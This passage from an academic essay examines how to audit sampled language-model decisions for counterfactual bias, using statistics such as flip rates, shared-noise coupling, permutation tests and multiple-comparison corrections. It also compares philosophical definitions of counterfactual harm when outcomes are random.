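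Even a small change to the text can be made in more than one way. Ul Haq and colleagues tested JEV, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers, with both names and explicit statements of ethnicity. Stating that a candidate was Asian rather than white made almost no difference, while Asian names lowered the score by 0.11 points out of 100 compared with white names. The effect is tiny, but it shows that a name can carry information besides the person's ethnic group.

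### Is unequal luck unfair in itself?

When two people from the same group submit identical applications to a model with an approval rate of 0.70, the model approves one and refuses the other 42 percent of the time. Neither applicant was discriminated against because of their group, but the refused one can still complain that like cases should be treated alike. Kusner and colleagues say only that it is unclear whether an independent source of randomness would count as unfair.

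One reply is that we often consider lotteries fair. John Broome (1990), in *Fairness*, argued that when several people have equal claims to something that cannot be shared, a lottery partly satisfies each claim by giving everyone an equal chance. This could justify a random choice between two equally good candidates for the last place on a shortlist. Some of the instability Ul Haq and colleagues found was of this kind, because the models' coarse scores left many candidates tied at the cutoff.

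The reply is much weaker for loans. A bank can usually lend to everyone who is likely to repay, so loans are not a scarce good. If our applicant meets the bank's standard, a 30 percent chance of refusal is a 30 percent chance of a mistake, and if she does not, approving her would be a mistake. A lottery is also fair only if people with equal claims get equal chances. A language model's probabilities come from its training, and nobody set them according to the strength of anyone's claim.

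A bank also can't get a fair lottery by asking the model to choose at random. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) tested this by giving models a choice between members of two groups and then swapping the order of the options. A model that chose at random would pick the same group both times in half of the cases. Most models still strongly favored one group, even when the prompt told them to answer randomly.

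Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral wrong in itself. They are more concerned about many institutions using the same system, so that one arbitrary rule excludes a person everywhere. On this view, randomness can help. If five banks use the same deterministic model, they all refuse the same applicants. If each bank instead samples independently and approves a given applicant with probability 0.70, the chance that all five refuse is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent. However, someone who can apply only once still has a 30 percent chance of refusal.

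The bank could remove the random draw by setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always gives its more likely answer. With approval rates of 0.70 and 0.60, the model would then approve both versions of the application and pass all three tests. But with the rates of 0.55 and 0.45 from the earlier loan example, which also differ by 10 percentage points, it would approve every such application from one group and refuse every one from the other. When the approval rates are close to 0.5, removing the draw can therefore replace random refusals in both groups with discrimination against one of them.

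A temperature of 0 doesn't remove all the luck either, because small differences in wording can still change the decision. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had language models rewrite 1,000 consumer complaints about financial companies in 36 styles that imitated people of different ages, places, education and social status, and told the models to preserve every fact. Three systems, including a language model at temperature 0, then decided whether the customer should receive money.

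Differences between groups were at most half a percentage point, but two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the time. Although some rewrites altered the facts, decisions also varied among those where a separate check found no important change.

Priest concludes that auditors should report differences between groups separately from the instability of individual decisions. This seems right, because a remedy for one may not help with the other. When Priest rewrote every complaint in one standard style before the decision, the gaps in GPT-4o-mini's decisions shrank by 94 percent for education and 87 percent for social status, but individual decisions were no more stable.

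## Testing a sampled model for counterfactual differences

The loan model approves an application with probability 0.70 for group A and 0.60 for group B. An auditor sees only individual approvals and refusals, which vary even when the prompt stays the same, and has to infer from them whether the probabilities differ.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's decisions vary from run to run. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 work through sixteen invented hospital cases and decide, for example, whether to admit the patient and what to prescribe. They ran each case ten times under identical conditions and compared the runs in pairs. A decision changed in 8.7 percent of the comparisons, a rate they call the *instability floor*. The rate was lowest for sending a patient to intensive care (2.2 percent) and highest for advising caution with controlled drugs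 (17.9 percent), for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models the floor ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent, with no clear relation to a model's size or maker.

### One draw per prompt

Many audits run each version of a prompt once and report the *flip rate*, the share of cases in which the decision changes. In a small pilot, Bellibatlu and colleagues changed a one-line description of the patient in four cases with six decisions each. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, changed 6 of the 24 decisions. Running the original description again changed 5. Without that second run, the 6 changes would have looked like evidence of bias. The pilot illustrates the problem, but its numbers are unreliable because some of the original prompts contained extra wording by mistake.

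Some algebra shows how little a flip rate reveals. If the approval probabilities are p and q, and we draw one decision independently for each prompt, then

$$P(\text{decisions differ}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)\,\big] + (p-q)^2$$

The first term is the average of the two prompts' floors, and only the second depends on the gap between their approval rates. For the loan model the floors are 0.42 and 0.48, so the flip rate is 0.45 + 0.01 = 0.46. A gap of 10 percentage points in approval rates adds one percentage point to the flip rate. To distinguish 46 percent from 45 percent reliably, an auditor would need about 39,000 pairs of runs of each kind. So a flip rate close to the floor isn't evidence that a model is fair.

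The flip rate is a weak measure because it ignores direction. The model approves group A and refuses group B in 28 percent of all pairs, and does the reverse in 18 percent, but the flip rate combines these into 46 percent. One draw per prompt can be enough if the auditor has many different applications and tests whether differences in one direction outnumber those in the other. But this test provides little information about any single application, and it can fail to detect a model that favors group A in some applications and group B in others.

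### How many draws it takes

Suppose the auditor wants to test one application. She accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 10 points. Let D be the decision for group A minus the decision for group B, with approval counted as 1 and refusal as 0. The usual approximation for the number of pairs is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \; \text{Var}(D)}{(p-q)^2}$$

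where 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk and 0.84 to the 80 percent chance. With independent draws the variances add, so Var(D) is 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45, and she needs about 350 draws per prompt.

With shared Gumbel noise and a one-token decision, the two decisions differ in only 10 percent of pairs, always in group A's favor. The variance falls to 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09, and about 70 pairs are enough. (The formula is slightly optimistic for so few changed decisions. An exact test needs 78 pairs.)

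Sharing the noise helps because the decisions tend to go the same way:

$$\text{Var}(D) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

The average of D does not depend on the covariance. It is 0.10 under any coupling, so both methods estimate the same gap in approval rates, and shared noise only makes the estimate more precise. For yes-or-no decisions, Var(D) is simply the share of pairs that differ minus the squared gap, so we can compute the number of pairs for any degree of sharing:

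| How the draws are related | Pairs with different decisions | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Gumbel noise | 10% | about 70 |
| Shared noise with a weaker effect | 20% | about 150 |
| Shared noise with a still weaker effect | 30% | about 230 |
| Independent | 46% | about 350 |
| As opposed as possible | 70% | about 540 |

The last row is a warning against sharing random numbers when the sampler re-sorts the tokens for each prompt.

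If the decision is a single token and the provider reveals the token probabilities, the auditor can read the approval rates directly and hardly needs to sample. She should still repeat the request a few times, because commercial services may report slightly different probabilities each time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives an example from GPT-4.1.

### Sharing noise in practice

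*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) uses shared noise to compare different models on the same prompt. The models run with the same random seed, which requires no extra computation. In one test, Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions in computer science. Estimating the difference in their accuracy to within about 3.4 percentage points took 40 percent fewer samples with shared noise than with independent draws. The saving reached 75 percent for more similar models and practically disappeared for very different ones. Shared noise should also reduce the number of samples needed to compare two prompts that differ in one word, at least for the first few tokens, because the model's probabilities will usually be similar.

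Young and Matthews (2026) found in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* that using the same seed helps less when replies are long. They gave models descriptions of patients in pain, changed only the patient's race and sex, and compared each reply with the reply about a White man for the same case and seed. When replies were short, using the same seed could help a lot. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, the decision to recommend a strong opioid differed in 5.7 percent of pairs with the same seed and 19.3 percent of pairs with different seeds.

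A larger second study covered 22 combinations of model and settings that accepted a seed. Sharing random numbers gave no benefit in half of them, including every one in which the model reasoned at length before answering, with replies averaging roughly 600 to 1,300 tokens. Shared random numbers have little effect once two texts diverge, so the covariance may be close to zero by the time the model reaches its decision. The auditor then needs as many draws as she would without sharing, but her estimate is still correct, so she loses nothing by trying.

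### When shared noise changes the ranking

Sharing noise does matter when the quantity itself concerns pairs of replies. Developers often rank models by showing a judge one reply from each of two models and counting how often each model wins. Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct an example with three models and two prompts, where each prompt has a better and a worse answer:

| Model | Chance of the better answer, prompt 1 | Chance of the better answer, prompt 2 | Win rate, independent draws | Win rate, shared noise |
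|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.157 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.162 | 0.030 |

Model 3 ranks first and model 1 last with independent draws, but with shared noise model 1 ranks first and model 2 last. The two win rates are different quantities, so more data would not make the rankings agree.

The same thing happened with real models, though less dramatically. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had six versions of Llama answer 500 questions with ten seeds each, and used GPT-4o as the judge. An 8-billion-parameter model tied for first place with a compressed copy of itself when the draws were independent, but ranked first alone when the models shared noise.

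They suggest that a model's apparent advantage in ordinary rankings may come from the randomness of sampling. In the three-model example, though, the conflict depends on how we count ties. A win rate counts only wins, and shared noise makes ties more common. If a tie counts as half a win, both methods rank the models 1, 3, 2, which is also the order of their average chances of giving the better answer. An auditor who asks a judge to compare replies to men with replies to women should therefore count ties as well as wins.

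### Testing whole replies

Once the auditor has her draws, she can use a *permutation test* to check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Suppose ten runs for group A produce seven approvals and ten runs for group B produce three. If the group makes no difference, the group labels on these decisions are arbitrary. So she pools the twenty decisions, repeatedly splits them at random into two sets of ten, and counts how often the sets differ by at least four approvals. This happens in 18 percent of splits, so seven approvals against three is weak evidence of a difference.

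The same procedure works for long texts if we replace the gap in approvals with a distance between two collections of replies. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which compares the average similarity of texts within each collection with the average similarity between the collections:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = (\text{similarity within A}) + (\text{similarity within B}) - 2\,(\text{similarity between A and B})$$

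For the loan model, let similarity be 1 if two decisions agree and 0 if they don't. The squared distance is then 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.54 = 0.02, which is twice the square of the gap in approval rates. So for a yes-or-no decision at one pair of prompts, this test amounts to comparing the approval rates.

For longer texts, we have to choose a measure of similarity. *Model Equality Testing* compares texts character by character to check whether a service is running the model it advertises. Character matching is sensitive enough to detect a small amount of extra training, but in a fairness audit it would also count every changed pronoun as a difference.

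*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) instead compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers computed from a text to represent its meaning. The method needs only repeated samples and an embedding program. It gives the size of the shift between the two distributions of replies and a p-value, the probability of a shift at least that large if the distributions were the same. It assumes that distances between embeddings match human judgments of similarity, which is a strong assumption when testing for fairness because a single "not" can reverse a decision while leaving most of the text unchanged. The result shows that the replies changed, but the auditor still has to find out whether anyone is worse off.

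### Many comparisons at once

An audit usually covers several groups and models, and the risk of a false alarm grows with every comparison. Young and Matthews collected 58,080 responses from 17 models, some tested with several settings. They used six emergency cases of their own and 50 from Q-Pain, an older set of cases written by a clinician. The patients belonged to one of four races and were men or women. Some prompts stated the patient's race and gender directly, and others only gave a name.

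Of the 1,386 comparisons with the White male patient, 25 had a p-value below 0.05. If nothing differed and the tests were independent, we would expect up to about 69. The tests weren't independent, because each set of seven comparisons used the same replies about the White man. None of the 25 remained significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false findings across the whole study.

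The *Holm correction* is a less sweeping method, applied here to each set of seven comparisons separately. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Six differences remained significant, and each was a higher pain rating or more opioids for Black patients. Researchers have found the opposite bias among human doctors.

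Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of draws an audit needs. If the auditor of the loan model tested seven groups against group A and required a p-value below 0.05/7 each time, she would need about 560 independent draws per prompt instead of 350.

A difference that fails to reach significance may still be real, so Young and Matthews also calculated what size of difference their data could rule out. On the Q-Pain cases, they could exclude any average difference of more than about a quarter of a point on a ten-point pain scale. They were less certain about opioids, since for 9 of 238 comparisons they couldn't exclude a difference of 10 percentage points in how often the model offered an opioid.

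Like the distribution test, these figures estimate the gap between two output distributions, but they are averages over cases, so opposite biases in different cases could cancel out. The differences between models were much larger than those between patients. The White male patient got the higher opioid dose in 6 percent of one model's replies and 93 percent of another's.

### More draws or more names

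Repeating the same prompt reduces sampling noise but provides no information about other prompts. Young and Matthews had six cases, so a test that treated each case as one observation could not give a p-value below 2/64, or 0.031, however often they ran each case. That is too large to be significant after correction for seven comparisons.

The same problem arises with names. In the first study, Gemma 3 gave every other group slightly higher pain ratings than White men when the prompt contained only a name. Nearly all of the difference came from Greg Baker, one of the two White male names. When the other groups were compared with Todd Walsh, the other White male name, the average difference was 0.01 points. An audit that used only Greg Baker might have reported the effect of one name as a pattern across seven groups.

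Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, shows how much the conclusion can depend on whether we count calls or names. Models from several providers decided how much to invest in a startup, while the founder's name and university varied. Each model evaluated 216 founder profiles 25 times each, for 5,400 calls per model, but the profiles used only 36 names. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 offered founders with French names more money than those with White American names, and a year later it no longer did. This change is highly significant if we count every call as separate evidence (corrected p < 0.001), but not if we count names (corrected p = 0.13). The first p-value applies to these particular names, while a claim about French founders in general needs the second.

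Other ways of indicating a user's group can give different results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found little average difference between Black and White users when names indicated race, but often found a difference when dialect or explicit statements did. In tests of GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues suggested better outcomes for Black users and others suggested worse ones.

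### Is it the group or just a change of wording?

A model may respond to any change in its prompt, whether or not the change concerns a demographic group. In Yang, Levy and colleagues' *Compared to What?* (2026), changing the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions altered DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.1 percent for paraphrasing one sentence.

Yang and colleagues then examined two Llama models on 100 medical cases with three questions each. They changed the patient's gender or the style of the text, and drew ten answers per prompt. In 14 of 24 combinations of change, question and model, a permutation test found more variation than repeated sampling alone would produce. But in 12 of those 14, the effect was not significantly larger than that of a paraphrase designed to change a similar number of tokens. (The two tests used different measures, so the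 paraphrases may not explain the whole drop.)

A paraphrase is a useful control for testing the claim that a model is especially sensitive to gender. It is less relevant to the distribution test. If naming group B lowers an applicant's chance of approval by 10 points, she is worse off even if a paraphrase would have lowered it just as much. The effects of paraphrases also tend to cancel out over many applications, while a consistent effect of the group does not.

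Direction therefore matters here too. Yang and colleagues reanalyzed 70 decisions about people, such as whether to grant a request. With the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average, equivalent to moving a probability from 50 to 73 percent. None of the 14 demographic changes, including this one, had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase. But the tests compared only the size of the changes, so they do not show that the average shift toward yes was due to chance.

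When Yang and colleagues did test direction, they found clear bias. They asked a model whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than with a paraphrase, because the model was usually too confident for the shift to change its answer.

### Audits of ordinary use

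Some audits cover a broad range of requests instead of a few decisions. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) studied whether OpenAI's chatbots treat their users differently by gender or race. They covered six models and 66 tasks, such as writing a résumé, and used millions of real interactions. Because there were too many replies for people to read, they had a language model look for harmful stereotypes and describe differences between groups, and compared its ratings with those of independent human annotators. Such an audit estimates how often a kind of difference occurs across the requests people make. It can't settle a particular user's complaint, because that would require a coupling.

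Certification also covers a whole collection of prompts, but it gives a bound on how often a model fails. *Lumos* (2025) describes a system for certifying properties of language models, including counterfactual bias. Some of its certificates use the Clopper-Pearson method, which turns a count of failures in a random sample into a confidence interval for the true failure rate. For example, if 1,000 sampled prompts produced no failures, the 95 percent interval would run from 0 to about 0.4 percent.

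The meaning of such a certificate depends on what counts as a failure. If an auditor ran each version of a prompt once and counted every changed decision, the certificate would mostly measure the model's instability. It makes more sense to count something recognizable in a reply or pair of replies, such as an insulting stereotype.

### Choosing the temperature

An auditor can reduce the noise by lowering the temperature, as the researchers behind *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) did when they set it to 0.2 for their comparison of GPT-4 and Llama. But the temperature changes the approval rates themselves. The table applies the formula for temperature to two loan models, each with a gap of 10 points at a temperature of 1 and only two possible tokens:

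| Temperature | First model: group A, group B | Second model: group A, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70%, 60% | 55%, 45% |
| 0.5 | 84.5%, 69.2% | 59.9%, 40.1% |
| 0.2 | 98.6%, 88.4% | 73.2%, 26.8% |
| close to 0 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 0% |

At a temperature of 0.2, the first model still has a gap of about 10 points, and the auditor could detect it with about 90 independent draws per prompt instead of 350. The second model's gap grows to 46 points. If the bank runs its model at a temperature of 1, neither result describes the decisions applicants face.

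Majority voting has a similar drawback. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' study, voting over five runs removed 39 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's instability, but it would widen the first loan model's gap from 10 to about 15 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend measuring the floor, like everything else in an audit, with the deployed system's settings.

The floor is needed even at a temperature of 0. That setting eliminated disagreement between repeated outputs for three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer. Outputs from a model on a commercial service still disagreed in 2.3 percent of comparisons, and the service reported 48 different system configurations over 400 calls.

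### Settings the auditor can't see

Commercial services may not let an auditor choose the sampling settings, or even see them. Bellibatlu and colleagues accessed the two Claude models in their study through a program that exposed none of these settings, so their results describe how those services behave at unknown defaults.

It is just as uncertain whether a seed will work. Young and Matthews used OpenRouter's option to refuse a request if the provider would ignore one of its settings. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no seed option through the provider they used, so they treated its replies as independent. A provider can accept a seed that has no effect, so they also compared how often replies changed with the same seed and with different ones. GPT-4.1 mini's replies changed no less often with the same seed, although they were short.

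Hidden settings can also invalidate a baseline. Tests for whether two services run the same model assume equal sampling settings, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out, and even copies of one model on a reputable service can produce noticeably different texts. An auditor should therefore measure the baseline on the same service and at the same time as the comparison between groups. Bellibatlu and colleagues advise running the prompts in random order. If all the runs for group A came before those for group B, a change in the service between them could look like discrimination.

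A provider may also change a model between audits. Facchini sent GPT-4.1 the same prompts in September 2025 and September 2026, using a model name that included its release date. Taken together, the nine effects of gender, origin and university changed significantly. Founders from elite universities received about €17,000 more than others in the first audit and about €13,000 more in the second, although that change alone was not significant when names were the unit of evidence. By the second audit, two of the three other models from the first no longer existed, and the third was no longer available through the same service.

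## Counterfactual harm when the output is a random draw

A language model can treat every group alike and still give someone bad advice. Suppose a man asks a model about a pain in his calf and gets the advice to wait a few days. The pain comes from a blood clot, which reaches his lungs. If he had sent the same message again, the advice would probably have been to see a doctor. To decide whether the model harmed him, we need to choose which alternative to compare with what happened, and work out how he would have fared under it.

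### A default action or a default utility

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what someone did with a *default action*, such as giving no treatment. They start from the most widely accepted view in philosophy, that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and turn it into an expected loss:

$$h(a, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y)\,\max\big(0,\ U(y^*) - U(y)\big)$$

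Here a is the action, y is its actual outcome, ā is the default action, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. Harm is the sum, over every outcome the default action might have had that is better than y, of the improvement in U weighted by that outcome's probability given what happened. Benefit is the same sum for outcomes that would have been worse, counting how much worse each would have been. On average, benefit minus harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default, so two actions can have the same expected utility even if one causes both more harm and more benefit than the other.

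Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a *default utility* d, the level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms her if

- the outcome is worse for her than d, and
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The amount of harm, which Beckers, Chockler and Halpern define in *Quantifying Harm* (2022), is

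$$\max\big(0,\ \min(d,\,U(o')) - U(o)\big)$$

where o is the actual outcome and o′ is the better one. If several alternatives qualify, we take the largest figure.

The amount of harm depends heavily on d. Leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where he can count on one, but not in a country where nobody expects it. In a medical example, a drug keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery either restores full health, with a utility of 1, or kills the patient with some small probability p. If d is 1, the drug causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of only p, so surgery is less harmful. But if the patient has got used to life on the drug and d is 0.5, the drug causes no harm and surgery an expected harm of 0.5p, so the drug is less harmful.

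The second condition relies on Halpern's definition of causation. The simplest test of causation is whether the outcome would have been different without the action, but this test fails when another threat would have produced the same outcome. Halpern's definition therefore also lets us hold other facts at their actual values while we suppose the action did not happen. If a poison kills a man an hour before a bomb would have, we can suppose that he took no poison while holding fixed the fact that the bomb did not kill him. He would then have lived, so the poison caused his death.

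Each side has a counterexample to the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the usual drug to a patient with a rare and terrible allergy to it. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, prescribing the drug cannot count as harmful if it is the default action. Richens and colleagues reply that this only means no action is harmful compared with itself. They describe an officer who doesn't try to save a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The soldier dies either way, but the officer harmed him under Beckers and colleagues' definition, because a rescue would have worked if we hold fixed that the first sniper did not shoot.

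### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate their definition with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 has a 60 percent chance of curing a patient, and otherwise the disease runs its usual course. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent of patients and kills the other 20 percent. They model each patient with three independent traits:

- Half of all patients are robust and survive without treatment.
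- Treatment 1 does nothing for 40 percent.
- Treatment 2 kills the 20 percent who are allergic to it.

Treatment 1 fails only patients who are neither robust nor responsive to it, so its survival rate is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Nobody who dies after treatment 1 would have lived without it, so its harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills patients who are both allergic and robust, so its harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. It has the same survival rate as treatment 1 because it saves more patients from the disease, 40 percent compared with 30 percent.

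A trial that recorded only treatment and survival would find no difference between the two. If we then assumed independence, the harm would be the probability of dying with treatment times the probability of surviving without it:

$$0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$$

This is the same for both treatments. It is correct for treatment 2, because the allergy has nothing to do with robustness, but wrong for treatment 1, because the patients that treatment fails to save would have died anyway. The model leaves out a cause of survival, the severity of the disease.

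We can correct the mistake without assuming that traits determine everything. Suppose the disease turns mild or severe purely by chance, and treatment doesn't affect which. We add severity to the model as a direct cause of survival, with no arrow from treatment to severity. Under Beckers's rule, a severe case would still have been severe without treatment, so treatment 1 again harms nobody. A model without severity is incomplete even though nothing causes the disease to turn mild or severe.

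Richens and colleagues mention in a footnote that independence is the standard assumption when people describe a medicine's harms as risks in clinical trials. Applying it to their own example would remove the difference that motivates their definition.

Beckers and colleagues get different figures for the same two treatments. They compare each option with all the others and take being cured as the default utility, since such effective treatments exist. A patient who dies after treatment 1 would have survived treatment 2 in 80 percent of cases, so the harm of treatment 1 is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The harm of treatment 2 is 0.20. It would also be 0.16 if harm required only that some other option would have saved the patient, because 4 percent of patients are allergic to treatment 2, not robust, and unresponsive to treatment 1, and would have died whatever the doctor did. Beckers and colleagues count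 these deaths as harm because the allergic reaction caused them, killing the patients before the disease could.

By the same method, withholding treatment has a harm of 0.46, since 92 percent of the patients who die untreated would have survived with one treatment or the other. Richens and colleagues assign it no harm because it is their default. Beckers and colleagues call this default highly problematic because a doctor who wanted only to avoid harm would treat nobody rather than use treatment 2. That is true, but Richens and colleagues don't recommend minimizing harm alone. They multiply harm by a *harm aversion* λ and subtract the result from expected utility. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so a doctor would choose no treatment over treatment 2 only if λ were above 3.

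### Harm when the mechanism itself is random

Richens and colleagues' formula needs little change for random mechanisms, because it already contains the probability of each counterfactual outcome. They compute this probability from background conditions, but we can compute it from the actualized refinement. In a complete model, the harm to a patient who died after treatment is q, the survival rate of untreated patients with the same causes. If p is the survival rate with treatment, the expected harm of treating is q(1 − p).

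With only two outcomes, the treatment with the higher p always has the lower harm, so counting harm separately can change the choice between treating and doing nothing, but not the choice between two treatments. This result doesn't apply to the two treatments in the example because the course of the disease is a further cause that we have to take into account.

Beckers and colleagues' definition needs more work, because its notion of causation assumes deterministic laws. Beckers supplies one for relational laws, which he illustrates with a well-known story. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's throw, since the bottle would have broken anyway. Beckers's definition has two steps:

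1. Simplify the model by deleting an arrow, here the one from Billy's hit to the shattering. The new law for the bottle allows every result that the old one gave for some behavior of Billy's rock. If Suzy's rock hits, the bottle shatters. If it doesn't, the bottle may or may not shatter.
2. Ask whether the result depends on the supposed cause in the simplified model. If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle might have survived, so her throw was a cause.

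Beckers restricts which arrows we may delete, and no permitted deletion makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw. He defends the definition as useful for discovering causal structure. If we are unsure of a model, its simplifications are the rival models we should take seriously, and a causal claim means that the result depends on the cause in at least one of them. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) raises doubts about whether models of this kind can express everything that matters when actions unfold over time. It instead uses the situation calculus, a logic for sequences of actions.

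Beckers's paper doesn't discuss harm, but we can combine the two definitions. An action then harms someone if she ends up below the default utility and might have done better under an alternative. The word "might" makes this very permissive. Suppose chance alone decides who responds to treatment 1 and who reacts badly to treatment 2. Everyone who dies after treatment 1 might have survived treatment 2, so all these deaths count in full:

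| | Survival | Harm, Richens and colleagues | Harm, Beckers and colleagues, fixed traits | Same definition, pure chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 80% − 30% = 50% | 0% | 46% | 50% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% | 20% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% | 20% |

In the last column the two treatments look equally harmful, because a might-claim does not depend on how likely the alternative was to succeed. The obvious remedy is to weight each death by the probability that the alternative would have prevented it, which brings treatment 1 back to 0.16. Beckers leaves a probabilistic version of his definition to future work.

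The assumption about shared randomness also matters in Richens and colleagues' application to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. They took a statistical model from a meta-analysis of trials and measured harm against a dose of zero. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 milligrams a day. A slightly lower dose reduced the harm by 90 percent and the average effect by only 2 percent. The calculation assumes that a patient's random variation would have been the same at every dose, so it cancels out of the comparison. If we instead drew the variation independently for the dose of zero, even a trace of the drug would leave about half of all patients worse off than they would have been without it. Sharing the variation seems right if it reflects the patient's condition, and much less so if it comes from events after the dose, but we can't determine from the trials which is the case.

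### Should doctors count harm separately?

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argue that a doctor should consider more than whether a treatment raises the average recovery rate. Let B be the probability that a patient would recover only with treatment, and H the probability that she would recover only without it. If "first do no harm" gives H extra weight, the rule becomes

$$\text{treat if } B > (1+\lambda)\,H, \qquad \text{or equivalently if } H < \frac{p-q}{\lambda}$$

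because B − H always equals p − q. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the usual rule, which is to treat whenever p is larger than q. That is the case where λ is zero. Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud agree with them. As Watson and Beckers recount the dispute, these critics have two objections: that withholding treatment is the wrong default on philosophical and ethical grounds, and that H usually can't be determined without unrealistic assumptions.

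Beckers and colleagues support the objection to the default. They point out that Mueller and Pearl's rule is a special case of Richens and colleagues' rule and also treats doing nothing as harmless. They add that the dispute concerns a single patient, while health policy deals with groups.

Watson and Beckers answer the objection about data by pointing out that applying the rule only requires showing that H is below the limit, not knowing its exact value. In the trial that all sides discuss, 49 percent of patients recover with treatment and 21 percent without it. If λ is 2, H has to be below 0.14. Watson and Beckers add invented records of patients who chose for themselves. In these records, 70 percent of patients took the treatment, and 40 percent of them recovered, compared with 47 percent of those who didn't take it.

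| What we assume or know | Range for H | Verdict if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The trial alone | 0 to 0.21 | undecided |
| The trial and the records | 0 to 0.16 | undecided |
| Also, treatment never lowers anyone's chance of recovery | 0 to 0.115 | treat |
| Also, treatment never prevents a recovery | 0 | treat |

The assumption in the third row suits random mechanisms better than monotonicity, the assumption in the last row. Watson and Beckers also found that the bounds are enough to decide in favor of treatment in an example that Dawid and Senn gave to show that H remains unknown. Beckers had predicted in 2024 that nondeterministic models would allow a compromise between the two camps.

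In a causally complete model with no other causes of recovery, B is p(1 − q) and H is q(1 − p). The rule then reduces to a comparison of odds:

$$\frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)} > 1 + \lambda$$

For the trial, the ratio is about 3.6, so a doctor with a λ of 2 would treat. In the records, patients who choose treatment differ from those who don't, so this simple model isn't complete. When the formula holds, Mueller and Pearl's rule amounts to requiring a larger effect before treating.

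Random mechanisms also raise the amount of harm. Suppose recovery is random, and the recovery rate is one half with or without a certain pill. Independence implies that the pill harms a quarter of patients and benefits another quarter. Watson and Beckers conclude that a λ chosen for deterministic patients is too strict, and suggest using the harm of such an ineffective treatment as a reference point. If the pill is inert, though, the model should have no arrow from the pill to recovery. Every patient then keeps her actual result in the counterfactual, so the harm is zero.

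I would count harm separately when it reflects a discoverable difference between patients, but not when it comes from chance alone.

A doctor who could test for robustness would leave robust patients untreated and give treatment 2 to the rest. Survival would rise from 80 to 90 percent, a gain equal to the harm of 0.10. If the harm came from pure chance, no test could produce this gain, because there would be nothing to test for before the patient takes the drug.

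### The sampler and the person who reads the reply

A model's advice affects someone through a chain of causes, and the person adds causes that the model never sees:

$$\text{prompt} \to \text{reply} \to \text{what the person does} \to \text{outcome}$$

With ideal draws, only the first link is causally complete. What the man with the painful calf does depends on how worried he is and how far away the nearest clinic is, and the outcome depends on whether he has a clot. It is therefore reasonable to assume independence for the reply, but we usually have only bounds for the outcome.

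Random sampling does help an operator compare the effects of different replies. Among people who send the same prompt, chance alone decides who gets which reply, so an operator who could follow up on them would have something close to a randomized trial. Suppose 90 percent of the replies to prompts like the man's are "see a doctor" and 10 percent are "wait." Things turn out well for 95 percent of the people who get the first reply and 80 percent of those who get the second. Suppose also that 85 percent would do well with no answer at all. The overall rate with the model is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 93.5 percent, so on average the model helps.

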